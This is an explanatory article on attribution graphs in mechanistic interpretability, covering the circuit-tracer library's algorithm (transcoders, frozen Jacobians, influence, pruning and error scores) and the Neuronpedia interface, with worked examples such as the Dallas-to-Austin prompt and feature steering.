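# Scaling circuit tracing: open tools for attribution graphs and their automated analysis

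## What is an attribution graph, and how does a person read one?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to reach one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the prompt, possible outputs, and units inside the model that often match a concept a person can name. Weighted edges show how strongly one node directly affected another. Circuit tracing is the search for these units and how they affected one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand.

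Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. Since May of that year, anyone has been able to generate them for certain open-weight models (models whose parameters the developer has published) with the free software library circuit-tracer or on the website Neuronpedia. Interpreting a graph takes a few hours even for a prompt of tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

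### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or special characters. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores translate into probabilities for the next token.

At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers. The list starts as a stored representation of the token, and a stack of layers then updates it in turn. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, which both read the current list and add their results to it without overwriting it. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as "a running sum of outputs of all components so far". The addition matters for circuit tracing because one can always separate such a sum into what each earlier part contributed,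 as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produces its answer at the position of "is", so anything it has computed at "Dallas" or "capital" can only reach that position through attention. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works within a single position. It consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to that number.

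### From neurons to features

Most researchers gave up on using neurons, the obvious choice, as the nodes of a diagram because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons have nonzero values so often that it is hard to tell when one is firing.

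Researchers therefore trained additional networks to re-express a model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active on any given input. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, takes the numbers at one place in the model and reconstructs them from features. A person can often name what such a feature responds to, but its effects are harder to trace. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, an autoencoder feature is typically a blend of a great many neurons, so following it through the next MLP layer requires accounting for all of those neurons at once, and the result holds only for the input being studied.

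They got around this with the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of a whole MLP layer from the same input, with a penalty for activating many features. Each feature detects one pattern in the residual stream and writes another back. Its effect on a later feature depends on how active it is on the prompt and how well the pattern it writes matches the one the later feature detects. This match is the same for every prompt, so researchers can study it without choosing a particular prompt. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, the tokens that would activate it most were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on another small model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from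 an autoencoder. With samples that small the two are about equal, so making tracing easier did not seem to make the features harder to interpret.

The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to the output of their own layer, while those of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to the outputs of all later layers, which makes graphs shorter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. Cross-layer transcoders collapse these into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is far easier to read but departs from the original model, which may carry out the computation in many small steps.

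Individual neurons are easier to read than their reputation suggests, at least in the later half of a model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found many features that nearly coincide with a single neuron of the original model. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features account for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity. Neurons were also about as readable as transcoder features when the comparison covered only their strongest activations, though their meanings were more mixed at weaker activations. Transcoders keep an advantage for narrow concepts. In a search for units that respond to a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in about three quarters of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

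### A stand-in for the model

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, built from units that people have some hope of interpreting. The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues made for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, though they had excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident. If the replacement model predicts a different token, it is little help to a researcher who wants to know why the original predicted "Austin".

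For this reason they build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt, measure what the transcoder failed to reproduce at every layer and position, and add exactly that amount back in. They also fix the attention patterns (which positions draw information from which) at their values in the original. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Each amount added back appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them; Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". The graph has four kinds of node: tokens of the prompt, active features, errors and outputs.

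Fixing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the model picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it. Work on this gap continues, and in 2026 Neuronpedia featured a version of the Dallas graph with interpretable attention units from the group OpenMOSS.

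### Where the method came from

Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method and describes its core as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Outsiders could browse the finished graphs but could not make their own, because Haiku's parameters are private and, as Hanna and colleagues note, no public implementation of the algorithm existed when they began writing theirs.

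Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools as open source on 29 May 2025. According to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in its fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who worked on the original papers. Decode Research, which runs the Neuronpedia website, built the library into the site. Early users could trace Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, both far smaller than the frontier models of the day.

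### Reading the Dallas graph

The standard teaching example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The output alone doesn't show whether a model did the same or memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

A reader starts from a graph that software has already pruned to its influential nodes and edges. They begin at the output node for "Austin" and follow the strongest edges backwards, some of which lead to features in late layers. For each feature, the reader looks at the snippets of text on which it is most active and the tokens it pushes the model to produce. These two displays can support different labels. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about various landmarks in central Texas,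 but the token it promotes most is "Austin". Its push towards "Austin" is what matters on this prompt, so they labelled it "say Austin" and grouped it with other features that do the same. A group of features with one role and one label is called a supernode.

Other edges lead to features that promote capitals in general. One mostly promotes the capitals of American states. Another mostly promotes national capitals, though the texts that activate it most strongly are lists of American states with their capitals. A third promotes tokens that look unrelated, but it is often active just before a name like Paris, Warsaw or Canberra. Lindsey and colleagues put all of them into a "say a capital" group. That is a reasonable judgement, but another reader might have kept the American and national ones apart.

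The path back from "say a capital" leads to the word "capital" in the prompt. Four features there respond most strongly to that exact word. Others are more abstract. One is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another on words for "capital" in several languages. Their differences don't matter for this prompt, so the reader puts them in one group too. The remaining path, from "say Austin" and the output itself, leads back to several features that respond to different topics related to Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. These features get their input mainly from "Dallas" features, and some from "state" features.

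The reader can now hypothesize that "Dallas" and "state" together activate Texas features, while "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote the name of some capital. Under this hypothesis, the Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" group. The graph also has an edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

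Anyone can try the exercise on Neuronpedia's public graph for Gemma-2-2B, which uses per-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues repeated it without transcoders, tracing a similarly worded question through the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 influential neurons, picked by hand 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into the same six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same groups appeared in a different model with a different kind of node, but some of the resemblance may come from how they chose the 23, since they already knew which groups the earlier study had found.

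Even a correct reading of the graph covers only this one sentence. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by five organisations from August 2025, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about places in general.

### Why a test must follow

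So far, the hypothesis is only about the local replacement model. That model gives the same answer as Haiku because its builders added back whatever was missing, so the match doesn't show that Haiku itself uses Texas as an intermediate step. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another in a long chain, which is invisible in the cross-layer graph. If the original model uses such a chain, the cross-layer graph gets the mechanism wrong even though the answer is right.

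People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues admit that, going by text snippets alone, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because arithmetic has exact answers to check against, unlike concepts such as "Texas".

Researchers can test a hypothesis like this by steering, which means running the original model with a group of features set to chosen values and observing the output. The Dallas hypothesis predicts that suppressing the Texas features should stop the model from answering "Austin" but leave it inclined to name a capital, while suppressing "capital" should leave the Texas features largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring any such effect, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. When they replaced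 Haiku's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed to "Sacramento". They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, because their procedure holds part of the network fixed during steering, and features within that part will respond as the graph predicts even if the graph is wrong about the model.

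## How does the circuit-tracer library build a graph?

The circuit-tracer library takes a prompt, an open-weight model and a set of transcoders for that model. It returns a large table of the direct effect of every node on every other node, and the graph on screen shows the most important part of that table. In Python, one call loads the model with its transcoders and a second computes the table.

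Hanna and Piotrowski presented the library at an academic workshop in November 2025, with their mentors Lindsey and Ameisen as co-authors. They first kept the code under the GitHub account safety-research, and it has since moved to Decode Research's account. According to Decode Research's *Releases* page, the library officially joined the organisation with version 0.4.0 in February 2026.

The library uses the algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes it step by step for per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study how Alibaba's Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun the model has not produced yet.

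### Recording the run

The library first runs the prompt through the model and records the input to every MLP layer at every position. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which is the pattern it detects, and a decoder vector, which is the pattern it writes. The better the MLP's input matches the encoder vector, the higher the feature's pre-activation. An activation function then sets low pre-activations to zero, and the result is the feature's activation.

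The transcoder estimates the MLP's output by multiplying each active feature's decoder vector by that feature's activation and summing the results. The library stores the difference between the MLP's actual output and this estimate as an error node.

The number of active features varies widely between transcoders. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had an average of 88 active features per token. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced a Gemma 3 model that accepts images as well as text. They allowed 48 active features in each of its 34 layers, which gives up to 1,632 possible nodes per position.

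### Freezing what is not linear

Measuring how much each feature contributed to a later one requires the contributions to add up to the later feature's value. In an ordinary language model they don't, partly because attention patterns shift whenever the residual stream changes. Normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, is another reason. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a large contribution from one feature shrinks all the others.

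The library avoids both problems by holding the attention patterns and the divisors at their values from the original run. It also treats feature activations as fixed, so an effect cannot pass through one feature to reach another. Information can then move only forward along the residual stream or between positions through fixed attention weights. Both operations are linear, meaning they only add numbers and multiply them by constants. A feature's pre-activation is therefore the sum of earlier nodes' contributions, plus constant terms that have no node.

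Hanna and colleagues explain that one older method switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model each time, which was slow, while faster methods only estimated the effects. Freezing the model makes the direct effects exact, but only for the frozen model, so they leave out any change in where the model attends.

### Choosing the outputs to explain

A model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the library explains only the most likely ones. By default it takes the smallest group of tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten tokens. Each becomes an output node. The library represents each node by the vector the model uses to compute that token's score, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

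Since version 0.4.0, users can also choose any tokens to explain, or explain the difference between two tokens' scores. Explaining the difference would suit the choice between "a" and "an", because it would leave out whatever raises both scores equally. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the influence in their graphs runs through features that detect the need for an article and promote both forms.

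### Computing the edges

The library computes the edges with backward passes, which are normally used to train neural networks. A backward pass starts from one number and measures how sensitive it is to every earlier number in the computation. The library starts each pass from a feature's pre-activation or an output token's score, which gives all the edges into that node. Repeating this for each feature and output completes the table.

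For per-layer transcoders, the weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

weight(s → t) = aₛ · dₛᵀ J eₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. J, the frozen Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream where the source writes carries over to the place where the target reads. It adds up every route between the two places. At each step, a route either stays at its position or moves to a later one through an attention head, with that head's fixed weight.

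If both features are at the same position and attention plays no part, the weight is the source's activation times the dot product of the two vectors, scaled by the normalisation. The weight is positive if the source raised the target's pre-activation and negative if it lowered it. If the source is a token or error node, the library uses the token's embedding or the error vector in place of aₛ and dₛ.

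A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the library adds up everything it wrote before the target's layer:

weight(s → t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ,ₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers l from the source's own layer to the last one before the target. The graph shows this sum as a single edge, so a reader can't see at which layer the effect arose. But the average path from prompt to output is shorter. For one analogy that Ameisen and colleagues measured, it was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

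### From direct effects to influence

A feature can strongly affect the output without having a strong edge to it. For example, "Dallas" features can act through "Texas" features. To find such features, the library computes each node's influence on the output through all paths.

It first drops the minus signs from the edge weights and then divides each weight by the total entering the same target. Each node's incoming edges now sum to 1, so every edge is a share of its target's input. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A contains all paths of one step, A² all paths of two steps, and so on, so the sum over all paths is

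A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can go on for ever. If there are several output nodes, the library averages the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

In an invented example, a graph has one token, an early feature, a late feature, an error node and one output. The output receives 6 from the late feature and 2 from the error node. The late feature receives 3 from the early feature and 1 from the token, and the early feature receives all its input from the token. As shares of each node's total input, the output receives 0.75 from the late feature and 0.25 from the error node, and the late feature receives 0.75 from the early feature and 0.25 from the token.

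| Node (invented example) | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Late feature | direct: 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Early feature | through the late feature: 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Token | through the late feature only: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875; through both features: 1 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Error node | direct: 0.25 | 0.25 |

The token has no edge to the output at all, yet it is as influential as the late feature.

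Because the minus signs are dropped, a feature that suppressed the answer gets the same influence as one that promoted it equally strongly, and two large effects that cancel out both count in full. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. Influence still predicted the change better than a feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. They also compared one feature's influence on another with the measured effect of switching off the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

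### Two scores for what the graph leaves unexplained

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of all tokens and error nodes add up to 1. In the invented example, the token has an influence of 0.75 and the error node 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.75.

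The completeness score is more lenient. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of input that does not come from errors, then averages these shares, weighted by the nodes' influence. The output's influence counts as 1. In the example, the output gets 0.75 of its input from the late feature, and neither feature gets any input from errors. The completeness score is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5625) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.5625), or about 0.89.

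Now suppose the early feature gets its input from a second error node instead of the token. The replacement score drops from 0.75 to 0.19, because only the short path from the token through the late feature is left. Completeness drops less, to 0.65, because the graph still accounts for the late feature's immediate inputs. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as giving "partial credit".

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores also matters in real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs are almost equally complete, but the per-layer graph traces much less of the answer all the way back to the prompt.

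### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the library prunes the graph before displaying it. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that holds 80 per cent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together hold 98 per cent of the total score. Hanna and colleagues document these thresholds as the command-line defaults for version 0.5.0, though the example in their paper uses 95 per cent for edges.

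This rule removes even a strong edge if the edge leads to a feature that hardly affects the output. Yang and colleagues describe a simpler rule that removes only the edges below a fixed size, and so would keep such an edge.

The share of influence a graph keeps can differ from the share of the answer it explains, because nodes along the same path each count separately. In the invented example, the influences add up to 2.3125. The late feature and the token hold 65 per cent of this total, and adding the early feature brings the share to 89 per cent, which passes the 80 per cent threshold. The library would therefore keep these three nodes and remove the error node, and the graph would not show that a quarter of the output's input is unexplained.

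For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. They report the following results for the made-up name "International Advanced Security Group", which the model has to abbreviate:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

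Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 per cent removes three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read, and they call the choice arbitrary. With these defaults, pruning typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

### Memory and speed

Transcoders take up the most memory. Each layer's transcoder for Qwen-3 has 163,840 features, and a full set is often much larger than the model itself. By default, the library leaves the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed, which keeps memory use close to what the model needs by itself. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B, which Google's Colab notebooks provide for free, and up to 40 GB for larger models. The whole model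 has to fit on one processor.

Long prompts are harder to handle because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and each feature needs its own backward pass. The table also grows with the square of the number of nodes. The library runs the backward passes in batches, 256 at a time by default, and it can limit how many features it traces. It originally traced all of them unless the user set a limit, but version 0.5.0 traces at most 7,500 by default, the same limit Hanna and Ameisen used in their study.

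The library chooses which features to trace by working backwards from the outputs. It repeatedly estimates influence from the edges computed so far and traces the most influential features next. With transcoders as dense as those of Yang and colleagues, five tokens could activate more features than the limit of 7,500. On longer prompts, the library would then leave most active features untraced, so the limit would shape the graph before pruning began.

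With this limit, Hanna and Ameisen computed each graph in seconds for the Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and in a minute or two for the one with 14 billion. Computing a graph is far quicker than reading one. The library's developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. The documentation for version 0.5.0 also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion.

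### Steering while the model writes

The library can also change feature activations during a run, to test hypotheses drawn from a graph. The user specifies a layer, position, feature and new activation value. The library multiplies the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector and adds the result to the MLP's output. It can do this for a single prediction or continuously while the model generates longer text.

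Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph for this prompt contained features for Spanish. When they held these features at −2 times their original values, the model switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on this model. Setting the Texas features to minus four times their activations and the California features to ten times theirs made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, with a probability of 30 per cent. Such strong settings are common. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc" and report that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the output meaningfully. A successful swap therefore shows that the features can steer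 the answer, but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute without intervention.

By default, the library recomputes later features after each change, so the change can affect them. Users can also fix the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers to test an edge more precisely, or freeze all other features to isolate a direct effect.

Hanna and Ameisen used this last option to study how a model chooses between "a" and "an". They took prompts on which the model had chosen the wrong article and multiplied the features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", by five. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct. When they froze all other features, the same change hurt as often as it helped. The noun's features therefore seem to work largely through other features that promote "a" or "an".

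### Releases

The first public version, from May 2025, worked only with per-layer transcoders. The main changes since then are:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 5 August 2025 | Cross-layer transcoders; loading of weights only when needed; simpler steering of longer texts |
| 0.3.0 | 8 January 2026 | A second way of running models, through the NNsight library; Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 |
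| 0.3.1 | 14 January 2026 | Corrections to error nodes |
| 0.4.0 | 23 February 2026 | Free choice of the outputs to explain |
| 0.4.1 | 28 February 2026 | A newer, faster version of NNsight |
| 0.5.0 | 18 April 2026 | Top-k transcoders; feature descriptions stored on the user's own computer |

Before version 0.3.0, the library could only run models that TransformerLens, another interpretability library, supports. It can now run many more through NNsight, but this option is still experimental and slower. The library also works with top-k transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for them so that people could use a set that Zhao and colleagues at Meta had trained.

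Neuronpedia has since written interp-engine, a new program for running models. Lin (2026) presented it in *Introducing* on 31 August and described it as built to run all of the site's production work, including circuit tracing. He reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on one large model, but that figure is for running the model, not for building graphs.

Version 0.3.1 fixed how the library computes errors for transcoders with a skip connection, a direct linear link from input to output alongside the features. The library had previously left this link out, so the error nodes and the edges leaving them were too large. This affected graphs made with such transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3, and those from before 14 January 2026 probably understate how much of the model's computation the transcoders captured.

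## What can a reader do in the Neuronpedia graph interface?

Neuronpedia runs the circuit-tracer library on its own servers, so a reader can make, label and test a graph in a web browser without writing code. The library can also open a similar interface on the user's computer. When Hanna and colleagues compared the two in November 2025, only the website had automatic feature descriptions and a way to save and share graphs.

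### From a prompt to a labelled subgraph

To make a graph, the reader clicks "New Graph", picks a model, picks a set of transcoders if the site offers more than one, types a prompt and clicks "Generate Graph". According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the graph appears a few seconds later. Advanced settings control how the site generates and prunes the graph, and the reader can prune it more heavily afterwards. For example, Hanna and colleagues link to their Dallas graph with the node threshold at 0.6 instead of the default 0.8, which leaves fewer nodes.

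The interface has four panes. The first shows the pruned graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the model's layers stacked above them. Clicking a node brings up the second pane, a list of the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most. If the node is a feature, the third pane shows the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. The fourth pane shows the subgraph, which contains the nodes the reader has chosen to keep.

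A reader can pin a node to copy it into the subgraph, along with its edges to other pinned nodes. In the library's version of the interface, they do this by holding Ctrl or Cmd and clicking on the node. They can also merge several nodes into a supernode by holding G while clicking on them, and change the supernode's label by clicking on the text below it.

The web address of a graph stores all these choices, so anyone who opens the Dallas link can see what its annotators did. They pinned 26 nodes: the output, three tokens of the prompt and 22 features. They put 19 of the features into five supernodes:

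| Label | Features | Position in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The features' positions give information beyond their labels. All six grouped Texas features are at "Dallas", which suggests that the model had identified the state before it reached the end of the sentence. One of these features is also active at "is", where the annotators pinned it but left it out of the group.

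When readers hover over a feature, the site shows a short description written by a language model. For layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions come from a method that Neuronpedia developed for the launch. The site's older method mostly considered the tokens on which a feature is active. The new one also gives the language model the tokens that the feature promotes and those that come right after its strongest activations. For one feature in the "capital cities" supernode, the older method's description was a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method's description was "cities", which is much better but still broader than the label the annotators chose. For another feature, the older method produced "citation numbers" and the new one "say 8", because the next token in the examples was always "8".

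Lin warns that automatic labels are often wrong, and that the new method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts because it mainly looks at lists of tokens. A reader who disagrees with a label can write their own.

Readers can share a subgraph by copying its URL, and can also save subgraphs and reload them. Neuronpedia added several more functions in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Readers can now download a graph together with its labels, and a "Remix" button lets them edit the prompt and generate a new graph, for example with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". For Gemma-2-2B, they can also switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompt to check quickly whether an interpretation depends on the choice of transcoder.

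The site also began to show replacement and completeness scores for both the whole graph and the subgraph. If the subgraph's scores are far lower, much of the explanation runs through nodes that the reader left out. This can be hard to notice without the scores, because a subgraph of 26 nodes can look complete once the reader has removed everything that didn't fit.

People can also upload graphs made with other software, and early examples came from the research groups Goodfire and EleutherAI. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describes a file format with fields for labels, pinned nodes, supernodes and a free-text description, but none for the results of a steering test. Someone who opens another person's graph therefore can't tell whether its author tested the labels, unless the author mentions it in the description.

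### The Dallas test

Readers can steer the model from the graph page. They pin at least one node, click "Steer" and choose how strongly to raise or lower a feature or a whole supernode. At first, people could make graphs on the website but needed code to steer. Lin (2025) announced the change in August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

Lin demonstrated this on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" supernode instead made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York.

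Both wrong answers fit the hypothesis, because the model still had the right state when "capital" was suppressed and still named a capital when "Texas" was suppressed. If suppression had simply damaged the model, we would have no reason to expect each error to match the missing step. Lin calls the result "pretty strong evidence" for the hypothesis, though not proof.

That seems about right for the claim that the two groups do different jobs, but the test is weaker evidence that the labelled path is the main one. The hypothesis doesn't predict New York in particular, so "Albany" only confirms that the model would still name some capital. The result is also compatible with other routes to "Austin", such as the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lin did not show what happens when one suppresses unrelated features equally strongly, and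 without this comparison we can't rule out that "Albany" is just the model's fallback answer when disturbed.

In a third test, Lin added a California feature that was not in the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". To add a feature, a reader clicks "Add Feature", searches for a suitable one, and chooses a position and a strength. Lin recommends looking in the later layers. That makes the test easier to pass but harder to interpret, because a late feature may promote "Sacramento" directly. The answer would then change even if the model never combines a state with "say a capital". A reader can partly check for this by seeing whether "Sacramento" is among the tokens the feature promotes most.

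It also helps to look at tokens other than the most likely one. When Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California in code, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, but most of the probability was on tokens other than "Sacramento". "San", which could begin the name of several Californian cities, had 11 per cent. This suggests that the model switched to California more reliably than to its capital.

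### Working in bulk

Everything on the site is also available through its programming interface (API), according to Neuronpedia's home page. One line of Python generates a graph, and a script can loop over thousands of prompts. The site limits the number of requests per user, but Lin offered researchers a higher limit for free for a set period.

According to the documentation of Neuronpedia's graph server, a graph for the prompt "1 2 " takes up about 2 megabytes, and some graphs exceed 100. The documentation's example request keeps 85 per cent of the edge score and traces at most 5,000 features, while the library's defaults are 98 per cent and 7,500. It is therefore worth checking the settings before combining graphs from the two sources, because some of the differences between graphs may come from these settings.

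Scripts can also run steering tests. Each request specifies a feature by its layer and number, a position, and whether to switch the feature off or add a fixed amount to its activation. The documentation's example uses the French prompt "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Switching off a French feature and adding 350 to a Spanish one changed the most likely next token from "basket", at 55 per cent, to "baloncesto", at 30 per cent, and the model continued in Spanish. The server returns the most likely tokens with and without steering, so a script can record how much the probabilities changed and whether the answer did.

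Giuseppe Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) combines these functions. Birardi generated graphs through the API, measured how strongly their features responded to a set of additional prompts, grouped the features by rule and displayed the groups on Neuronpedia. Birardi had to supply the rules for grouping and naming, and the API handled everything else.

### Models and limits

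The site could trace only one model at its launch, and has added others gradually:

| Date | Models added | Changes to steering and prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemma-2-2B | Steering only in code |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-4B | Steering on the site for Gemma-2-2B only; Qwen3-4B prompts limited to 64 tokens |
| November 2025 | none | Steering for Qwen3-4B |
| January 2026 | Gemma 3 | none announced |
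| April 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, with attention nodes | none announced |

The 64-token limit was a serious restriction for Qwen3-4B, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Lin hoped people would compare this visible reasoning with the steps inside the model. But in one of the site's featured graphs for Qwen3-4B, a user asks the model its name and the model thinks for two short sentences. That graph already takes up 33 tokens, and chains of thought are usually far longer than two sentences.

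Lin attributed the limit to memory and promised to raise it soon. In August 2026, Lin wrote that with interp-engine the site could host larger models and allow more requests and longer inputs, but gave no figure for graphs. Graphs of long prompts are also hard to read. Since August 2025, readers have been able to stretch any graph of more than 16 tokens and scroll sideways, which separates the nodes but doesn't reduce their number.

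*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 became available through the library's NNsight option. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs, which use the OpenMOSS group's method, also partly explain attention. Lin and colleagues write that the site draws attention units as triangles to distinguish them from the round transcoder features. When a reader clicks on a triangle, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the model's attention from one position to another. The "Aunt Sally" graph lacked this information.

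By late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed more than 40 models, including ones as large as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Unlike most of the site's functions, graphs require a full set of transcoders. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the site introduced a sparse autoencoder at a single layer, which lets a reader look up features and steer with them but not trace a path through the model. The site also lists sparse autoencoders but no transcoders for the newer Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 models. According to the home page, the circuit tracer was last updated in April 2026. Neuronpedia has added several other interpretability tools since then.

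### How much people use it

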